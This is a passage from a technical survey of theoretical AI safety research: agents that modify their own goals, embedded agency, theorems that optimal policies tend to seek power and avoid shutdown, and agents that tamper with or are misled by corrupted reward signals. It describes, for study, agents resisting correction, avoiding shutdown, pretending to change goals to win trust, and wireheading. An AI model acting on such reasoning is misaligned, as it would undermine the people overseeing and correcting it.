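Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. If a design lets the agent's utility function change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. An agent forced by its design to explore at random may also remove the exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

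### Small errors that grow

The theorem assumes an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replace it with one whose choice may fall short of the best possible return by up to $\varepsilon$. Because of discounting, a loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start. An agent that is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum at the start can therefore turn itself into one that, at step $t$, loses up to

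$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the loss can reach 0.10 at step 23 and the whole available return of 10 by step 67. An agent with the same $\varepsilon$ that couldn't modify itself would stay within 0.01 of the optimum at every step. Under the agent's own discounting, the loss never exceeds 0.01, so the deterioration matters to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does.

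Errors in what the agent knows are less dangerous. A perfect optimiser whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step loses at most $2\times0.01/(1-0.9)=0.2$, and one whose probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01 loses at most 1.65. Neither bound grows over time, because the agent sees no benefit in a change that is bad according to its nearly correct knowledge. All these figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this fast.

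An agent could also keep its goals but damage its ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) studies when a learner that rewrites itself is still guaranteed to generalise from data to new cases. The guarantee depends on whether the whole family of predictors it could reach through its rewrites has bounded capacity, which is roughly a limit on how many different patterns those predictors can fit.

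### When other agents can see the change

Modification-independence rules out a case that Omohundro had already noticed, in which an agent gains by changing its goals because others react to the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that cover most such cases: the agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it adopts a new one, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

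In one game, an agent promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose her help adds 10 to the agent's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once Alice has helped, the agent gets 10 by breaking its promise and 7 by keeping it. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the agent gets 0. If the agent first visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise subtracts 5, it will prefer to reward her. Alice then helps, and the agent gets 7 by its original utility function.

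A realistic agent would make this change because it judges the outcome by its current goals and correctly predicts how it will act afterwards. It protects those goals only as long as keeping them is the best way to achieve them.

Such bargains can go wrong. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't accept less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will both get nothing. A series of changes can also lead an agent to oppose its original goal. For example, an agent that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that weights the two equally. They then meet a powerful agent that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so both agree. The first agent now works against paperclips, even though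 each change was an improvement according to the goal it had at the time.

Miller and colleagues suggest that the first agent could have ruled out any later change that was worse according to its original function. They add that partners will trust an agent less if it could easily change its new goals again. An agent would do even better by only pretending to change, so others would look for evidence that is hard to fake. These are arguments from simple games, and the paper doesn't prove how often the three conditions hold.

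### An agent inside the world it predicts

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. Everitt and colleagues relax this by letting the agent change itself, but every change is still a labelled part of an action with a known effect. A physical robot can change its future policy without any such label, for example by leaving a window open so that damp gets into its circuits. Tětek and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define self-modification for an agent without a clear boundary.

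*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes furthest in removing the boundary between agent and environment. In its model, the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version, where the agent is just a set of bits in the environment's memory, assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

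In their 2025 paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards and treats its own actions as free choices. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses one universal distribution to predict the alternating sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so its actions become evidence about which program is running the world. But joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so none of those programs fully describes its behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

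Their test world turns the sequence of copied bits, on which the unscaled universal prior can fail, into actions and rewards. Each reward equals the last action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's distribution gives the correct run of rewards a probability that tends to zero as the run gets longer, because its probability for the next correct reward keeps dropping noticeably below 1. If it drops to 0.9 on 100 occasions, for example, the probability of the whole run is below 0.00003. Under ordinary AIXI's distribution, the probability of the correct run never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying world is one of the programs in its mixture.

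Normalisation, which corrects the predictions of copied bits by scaling up the probabilities, also works more generally. In every deterministic computable world where the interaction never ends, it makes the predicted probability of the correct next observation and reward approach 1, whatever actions the adversary picks. This works because the lost probability had been assigned to the sequence ending, not to wrong rewards. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to worlds with chance events, but the question is open.

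Their main caveat is that joint AIXI's own policy picks the actions in use, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose the adversary's action sequences, which cause the failure. Neither the negative theorem nor the positive one, which is about prediction, therefore shows whether joint AIXI behaves well or badly.

### Agents that can predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, tries to include the agent's own behaviour in the hypotheses it considers. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single program that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes. If the agent's prior gives the true universe some weight, its predictions of observations and of its own actions converge to the truth. It is difficult to find a set of universes that contains the agent itself, because adding the agent to the set changes its beliefs and therefore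 its behaviour, so the version that was added no longer matches the agent.

The paper solves this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A program can use it to check whether the agent's predictive distribution gives the next bit a probability above some threshold. The definition is circular because that distribution is a mixture of programs that can use the oracle, but the paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists. The new oracle extends an older one, the reflective oracle, by leaving out programs that never produce an answer, whose probability the older oracle may assign arbitrarily. But every agent that uses the new oracle must have the same prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

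These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about others. An agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can cooperate, because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The same reasoning can strengthen a dogmatic prior, because the agent may treat departing from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

Accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Some of the paper's agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then assume they will act as their self-model predicts. For some environments and some choices of universal machine, such an agent never settles on the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses.

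### Which results about goals carry over

The hedonistic result needs the fewest assumptions. If an agent can fix its own utility at the maximum forever, no other plan can have a higher hedonistic value, whether or not the agent is embedded. Embedding may affect whether such a plan exists, since other parts of the world could undo the rewrite. For the realistic agent, goal preservation still holds under small errors in beliefs, utilities and discounting. But it fails in general for agents that choose imperfectly, and it can fail when others respond to the change. Everitt and colleagues name another untested case, in which the agent has to learn what its modifications do.

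Whether a fully embedded agent would preserve its goals is also untested. Joint AIXI and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* maximise a reward they receive as part of each observation, and the theorems about them don't cover a change of goal. The embedded agent that plans without a fixed limit assumes, like the ignorant agent, that the policy it is evaluating will choose all its later actions. The agents that plan a fixed number of steps predict their own later behaviour, which makes them more like the realistic agent. But their predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for the history that actually occurs, so an agent that has never rewritten itself may be wrong about what it would do after a rewrite.

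One open problem the paper lists is how an agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals. Wyeth and Hutter raise a related difficulty about the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. This version already has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat opportunities to improve itself.

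## Do most reward functions make it optimal to seek power?

One particular reward function gave the one-room robot a motive to block its owner's correction. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the broader claim, known as instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this claim into theorems about MDPs. They proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The implications depend on the exact meanings of "power" and "most".

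### A hall with two passages

A robot stands in a hall with two passages. The left passage leads to a dock that switches it off for good. The right passage leads to a kitchen and a study, and the robot can stay in either room forever. Each passage takes one step and gives a reward of 0. In this model, being switched off is a state like any other, so it can have any reward, and the robot collects that reward forever.

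There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three final places.

| Dock | Kitchen | Study | Optimal passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Right is optimal in four of the six cases, and the same is true for any three different rewards. If the dock has the highest reward, swapping its reward with either the kitchen's or the study's makes right optimal. Each reward function that makes left optimal therefore yields two that make right optimal, and these pairs don't overlap. With 99 rooms on the right instead of two, left would be optimal in one case in 100.

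### What "power" and "most" mean

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest expected return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The power of $s$ is an average over a distribution $\mathcal D$ of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

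Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. From the left passage the robot can only reach the dock, whose reward averages 1/2. From the right passage it can pick the better of two rooms, and the higher of their two rewards averages 2/3. The left passage therefore has a power of 1/2 and the right passage 2/3. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

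These figures depend on the distribution. If every reward function in it rewards only the dock, the left passage has more power. The theorems therefore start from any distribution, even one with a single reward function, and form its orbit, the set of all versions produced by permuting the states. A statement such as "right is optimal at least as often as left" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour right as favour left. Ignoring ties, "most" can therefore mean as little as half.

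The definition of power does not guarantee that most goals favour the more powerful position. In one of the paper's examples, with the same random rewards, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and is optimal a third of the time, while another leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal two thirds of the time. Power is an average over reward functions, so a large gain under a few of them can outweigh a small loss under many.

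### Symmetry, discounting and shutdown

For discounted rewards, the theorem requires the options on the right to include an exact copy of the options on the left, where an option is a list of discounted visit counts that some policy can produce. In the hall, swapping the two passages with each other and the dock with the kitchen turns the robot's only option on the left into one of its options on the right. The robot also has no other way to reach the states on either side. Under these conditions, going right is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor.

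A small change to the building breaks the symmetry. Suppose the dock is just inside the hall, so that going left switches the robot off at once, while going right still takes it through a passage. The passage's reward now affects the choice, so there are four rewards, which can be arranged in 24 ways. If they are 10, 9, 6 and 0, going right is optimal in 16 of the 24 arrangements at $\gamma=0.95$ but in only 10 at $\gamma=0.5$, because a short-sighted robot often prefers a good reward now to a slightly better one after a poor step.

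Turner and colleagues' other main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. The steps an agent takes before settling into its long-run behaviour don't affect this average, so only the long-run behaviour has to be symmetric. The theorem implies that if an agent could stay forever in any of two or more states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay there. The agent may still pass through that state on the way to another, but a shutdown state has no exit, so for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids shutdown entirely.

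Shutdown is the standard application because it easily meets the symmetry condition. Any other state where the agent could remain is a copy of the shutdown state. In the game Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

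Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### Decision rules that are not optimal

The matching argument for the hall doesn't depend on the agent being optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider any rule that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if every parameter that favours $A$ has $n$ permuted versions that favour $B$, with no overlap between the versions of different parameters. The permuted versions must also be parameters the rule could receive. For such a rule, at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$ in every orbit.

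This condition holds for a rule that picks a final outcome at random and for one that learns the rewards of its options by trial and error and then picks the best, but not for a rule that always goes left.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and scattered treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures can't make it leave. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train agents for many tasks.

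The result depends on what the permutation rearranges. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder at the start. If a rule assigns values to the five available moves, then under most settings the player makes one of the other four moves and dies. If the rule instead assigns values to later outcomes, the player climbs down under most settings, because it can reach more outcomes by staying alive. To apply the theorem to a real system, researchers would have to show that changing the reward redirects the trained agent towards different final outcomes.

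### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many of the reward functions in these counts. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only those in the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during the agent's training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both goals that fit its behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

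Krakovna and Kramar suppose that the agent then enters a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. Let $n$ be the number of new states for which the agent can achieve an expected discounted number of visits above 1. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must be higher than that of each of these states. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of any one of them makes carrying on the better choice. Leaving ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

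For example, suppose the robot can reach a room on its fifth step and then stay there. With $\gamma=0.9$ the discounted number of visits is $0.9^4/(1-0.9)\approx6.6$, so the room counts towards $n$. With $\gamma=0.5$ the number is only 0.125, so the room doesn't count. If nine rooms count, at least 90% of compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

The paper assumes that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set, and that the new situation doesn't lead back to any state seen in training. The proof also requires that no action available in training can lead to the new states, a condition the paper doesn't list. Otherwise, permuting a goal could move a high reward to a new state and make it optimal to abandon the training task, so the permuted goal would no longer be compatible.

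*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that this result replaces an idealised assumption about optimality with an idealised assumption about training. The random choice of goal seems to me the hardest part to defend. A robot that has learned to switch itself off at docks in 100 homes will probably do the same at the dock in the next home, because it looks similar. The theorem instead assumes that the new dock's reward was equally likely to be assigned to any other new state.

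### A count is not a probability

The critics discussed here dispute whether the theorems predict the behaviour of real systems, but they do not dispute the proofs. The open mathematical questions are about how far the results extend. Turner and colleagues would like versions for agents that see only part of their environment, for suboptimal policies, and for environments that are only roughly symmetric.

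If a designer gives a reward of 10 for the dock and 0 for everything else, an optimal robot goes to the dock, however many rooms there are on the right. The theorem counts reward functions equally, but designers do not choose them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points, though they add that it may be hard to specify a reward without bad power-seeking incentives. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes further and concludes that because most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That conclusion depends on how likely agents are to have each goal, which the theorems don't establish.

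The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values describes a robber. If blackmail and murder are also possible, many more permutations favour a crime, but this hardly makes a decent person more likely to commit one. That person's values came from their upbringing, just as an agent's values come from training. An agent that learned reasonably well from imperfect training might reliably value shutdown above harming people.

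The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the hall, replacing the dock's single off state with eight that the robot could choose between would reduce the share of cases in which right is optimal from two thirds to one fifth. If agents followed such counts, designers could remove the danger by offering them a big enough Dreamland. But the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do if they would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also models shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave.

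A defender can interpret the count as a description of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect the dock to have the highest reward. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts this interpretation and notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming. But the argument becomes less informative as designers learn more about what training produces.

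### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney's model drops the assumption that goals are sums of rewards. The agent has a utility function over final outcomes and maximises its expected value. The function is random and meets three weak conditions: permuting the outcomes doesn't change the probabilities, no range of utilities is impossible, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about.

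If one option's range includes all of another's and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the option with the larger range. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. With some idealisation, this covers survival, since an agent that survives could still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options can predict what random agents tend to choose. In a four-outcome version of his example, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice and makes the other three equally likely. The other option lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with the other three at 1/6 each.

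| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nearly all agents will choose the first option if nearly all are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations fit the assumption of random goals, so any measure of power that ranks one option above the other will be wrong for one of the populations.

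Either kind of agent would accept the power to bring about any outcome with near certainty, because its expected utility would then be close to 1. Tarsney therefore argues that instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power has drawbacks. How much the theorem predicts depends partly on how capable AI systems become compared with everyone else.

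Tarsney leaves two further questions open. An agent might find seeking power undesirable in itself, so no gain in power would be certain to attract it. Power also need not come at others' expense. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete control over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

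### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad's main target is the use of these theorems in arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

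Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the theorems do not establish it.

The second claim follows from the first more easily for an optimal agent than for a person, because an optimal agent always does whatever earns the highest return. But its reward function may include a large penalty for harming people, just as a person's values may rule out robbery. The theorems compare how many reward functions favour each option, but they don't measure how much harm an agent would accept to keep its options open.

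Thorstad also argues that shutdown avoidance helps explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but gives little reason to think that an agent would try. An agent could seek power, in the theorems' sense, to save whales. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would help supply that reason, but Thorstad points out that they offer no extended argument for it. Taking resources from people might also remove some of the agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

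*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version of the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports a dangerous form of the thesis.

Thorstad's reasons for expecting advanced systems to have acceptable goals are less convincing than his criticism of the theorems. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner anticipates this kind of evidence in his dissertation and replies that an AI may know what people want and still not act on it. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a moral limit in conversation, which is weak evidence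 that an agent would respect that limit when pursuing a goal.

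## Can an agent learn the true reward through a corruptible signal?

A reward-maximiser with a delusion box maximises the reward it observes. A designer might prefer an agent that uses the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and pursues the true reward instead. Everitt and colleagues (2017) studied when this is possible, using the corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP). As before, the observed reward in state $s$ is $\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s))$, where $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward. The number of states is finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

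The agent sees states and observed rewards, but never true rewards. It knows only that its world belongs to some class, such as all worlds with at most two corrupt states. Its worst-case regret is the highest undiscounted regret it could have in any world in the class.

### A mirror image for every world

If the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, no agent can do well. The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$, in which the true rewards are flipped and the corruption function undoes the flip:

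$$\dot R^-(s)=1-\dot R(s),\qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

The observed reward in the mirror world is $C^-_s(1-\dot R(s))=C_s(\dot R(s))$, the same as in the original world. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so it behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in $\mu$, it earns $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t-m$. The policy's regret is $M-G$ in $\mu$ and $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in $\mu^-$. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. If $\mu$ is the world where $M-m$ is largest, then $M-m$ is the most regret any policy can have in any world in the class, so every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that maximum. Everitt and colleagues call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

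In the one-room example, the sensor reads 0 when the room is dirty and 1 when it is clean or covered. The true rewards for dirty, clean and covered are 0, 1 and 0. In the mirror world they are 1, 0 and 1, as if the owner wanted dirt and the sensor were faulty in a different way. In the long run, a robot that vacuums averages 1 per step in the original world and 0 in the mirror world, while a robot that uses the rug averages 0 and 1. Choosing between the two strategies by coin toss gives an expected average of 1/2 in each world, which is the highest worst-case average possible for this pair of worlds.

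With more states, the worst case can be worse than the theorem's factor of two suggests. Suppose the agent can move freely among $n$ states that all give the same reading. There is always at least one state where it spends at most $1/n$ of its time, and that state could be the only one with any true reward. The agent's worst-case regret per step is therefore at least $1-1/n$. An agent that picks states at random achieves this bound.

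### Why two corrupt states can be enough

An owner who wants dirt is an unlikely possibility, and designers usually know something about how their sensors fail. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that make the problem easier:

- Safe states: some states, such as those in the lab, are free of corruption.
- Limited corruption: at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.
- Many good states: for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. For example, at least half have a reward of 1/2 or more.
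- Free movement: the agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay wherever it likes.

Even so, an agent's regret can be close to the maximum. Suppose a robot can go to any of five risky rooms and stay there.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D | Room E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if no room is corrupt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
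| True reward if A and E are corrupt | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner goes to room E. If A and E are corrupt, it gets a true reward of 0.2 per step when it could have had 1, so its regret is 0.8 per step. A more careful agent, which the paper calls the CR agent, maximises its expected true reward given everything it has seen. But its readings are the same in both worlds, so it has to choose the same room in both. If it chooses E, it has the same regret as the ordinary learner. If it distrusts the top reading and chooses D, it does badly in another world in the class, where A and D are corrupt and D gives a true reward of only 0.2. If it chooses A, it does badly when no room is corrupt.

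With $n$ risky rooms, the regret is $1-1/n$ per step, or 0.99 for 100 rooms. For the CR agent, the proof requires a prior that leaves it with a single favourite room after exploration, as almost all priors do. The safe states do not help, because visiting the lab gives the agent no information about room E.

This result concerns the worst world in the class. If the robot assigns a 1% probability to the world where A and E are corrupt, and otherwise expects no corruption, its expected regret from choosing E is only 0.008 per step. That estimate depends on an accurate prior, though, and corruption is often found in the very states a reward-maximiser seeks out. The robot in the shower and the boat that circles the lagoon, for example, both prefer the corrupt state because corruption raises the reward they observe there.

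### Reward as evidence about the goal

A year earlier, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gave a guarantee for an agent that treats reward as evidence about the true utility function. The agent starts with a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions, takes one action, receives one reward, and updates its beliefs.

Treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent wireheading. In the paper's chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose the game. It believes losing is worth −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. It can also set its reward sensor to any value. If it loses and sets the sensor to 1, its evidence will imply that losing is worth 1. It foresees this and gives the plan a value of 1, so it deliberately loses. In general, once the agent has received reward $r$ in state $s$, only utility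 functions that give $s$ the value $r$ remain possible, so its expected utility always equals its expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent may take. Let $B(r\mid s)$ be the probability the agent gives to receiving reward $r$ in state $s$, and let $C(r\mid s)$ be the total prior probability of the utility functions under which $s$ is worth $r$. An action is allowed only if

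$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ the action might lead to. Losing with the sensor set to 1 breaks this rule, because the agent is certain to receive a 1 but gives only a probability of 1/3 to the position being worth 1. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but its expected utility is $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

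For any allowed action, the agent's average belief after it sees the reward equals its belief beforehand. Since $B$ and $C$ agree, multiplying $B(r\mid s)$ by the updated belief in $u$ gives $C(u,r\mid s)$, the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function and that $s$ is worth $r$. Adding this up over all rewards gives back the prior:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(u,r\mid s)=C(u).$$

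Looking in a fridge can show whether there is milk, but deciding to look is no evidence either way. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually receives, but it can't choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction. The value of an allowed action becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s),$$

which no longer contains the reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

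The guarantee requires that $B$ and $C$ agree in every state where the sensor works and that at least one action is allowed. For the agent to learn the right utility function, the sensor must also work unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. This assumption excludes accidents like the shower, so the result is compatible with the later theorem about corrupt rooms. Some tampering also passes the test, such as a sensor stuck at 0 in the neutral position, because the agent expects a 0 there anyway, but the agent has no reason to break the sensor.

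Designers can make the two distributions agree by working backwards from the rewards the agent predicts in a few states where they are sure the sensor works. In a toy experiment with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, two such states were enough. An ordinary reward-maximiser always went to a state with a faked maximum reward. The restricted agent chose among allowed states, which under most settings included only states with a working sensor. The theorem covers a single action and a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to sequences of actions, and how much protection remains if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately.

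### Judging a state from somewhere else

In an ordinary CRMDP, the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other reading to check a corrupt one against. Everitt and colleagues' 2017 paper also studies decoupled feedback, where an agent in one state can receive information about another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask its owner about the reward for standing in the shower. In the formal model, an agent in state $s$ sees a randomly chosen state $s'$ and either a reward reading for it or a blank. Corruption depends on $s$, the state the agent is in. The agent can get wrong readings in at most $q$ states, and never in the safe states.

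The paper's smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. Each pair below lists the first state's reward and then the second's, with a dash for a blank.

| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require wrong readings from both states, which the limit on corruption rules out. With ordinary rewards, either reading could be the wrong one, so the agent can exclude only (1, 0).

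The example works because the two states agree. If the readings in state 2 were (1, 1), the agent would know that one of the states was corrupt but not which one. The general theorem therefore assumes that the agent can get readings of each state's reward from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, at most $q$ readings are wrong and more than $q$ are right, so a majority vote gives the true reward. Under this assumption, the agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time, and the CR agent's regret per step then falls to zero in the long run.

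The proof uses an agent that wanders at random until it has collected every reading, so the time limit is very generous. For ten rooms and three actions, the limit is 648,000 steps if the agent can get between any two rooms in an average of two steps or fewer, and more than a billion if the longest trip takes an average of five.

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare four kinds of feedback.

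| Feedback | Where the agent can learn a state's reward | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in that state | Only if no state is corrupt |
| Observed human choices | In states from which a person could soon reach it | Often not |
| Stories | Wherever the agent can hear a story about it | Plausibly, by majority vote |
| Occasional careful evaluation | In the lab, among other places | Plausibly, from a safe state |

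The second row refers to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers what a person wants from what the person does. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, a robot's camera malfunctions in the bathroom, so that whatever the owner does there looks like a wish to stay. Either a faulty camera or an owner who likes the bathroom would explain these observations. If what the robot sees in other rooms gives no evidence either way and it assigns a low probability to faults, it will stay in the bathroom forever. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of feedback, since this makes the theorem's condition easier to meet.

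The majority vote fails if the same error affects every reading. An owner who is wrong about what the shower is worth will be wrong in every room. The same problem arises with reward models whose scores depend on how an answer is presented. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proves that honest and inflated scores can have exactly the same distribution, so no detector that sees only the scores can reliably tell them apart. Scoring each answer in several presentations helps only if the inflation differs between presentations.

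A single trusted reading can also help, if the agent uses it well. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models one verified record in a corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) and asks them to diagnose the reward channel. As the title indicates, the models are better at recognising a corrupt channel than an honest one. Some asymmetry is expected in a general CRMDP, because one mismatch proves corruption, while one match leaves every other state unchecked. The paper also reports that the models don't always act on what they know, as in earlier experiments where models explained the right choice and then acted greedily.

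### Corruption with a recognisable pattern

An agent without a second source of information may still detect corruption if it knows what true rewards look like. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually from state to state and corrupt ones don't. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by at most that distance. The algorithm ranks states by how badly their observed rewards break this rule and removes the worst until no violations remain. It then gives each removed state the lowest reward that the rule allows.

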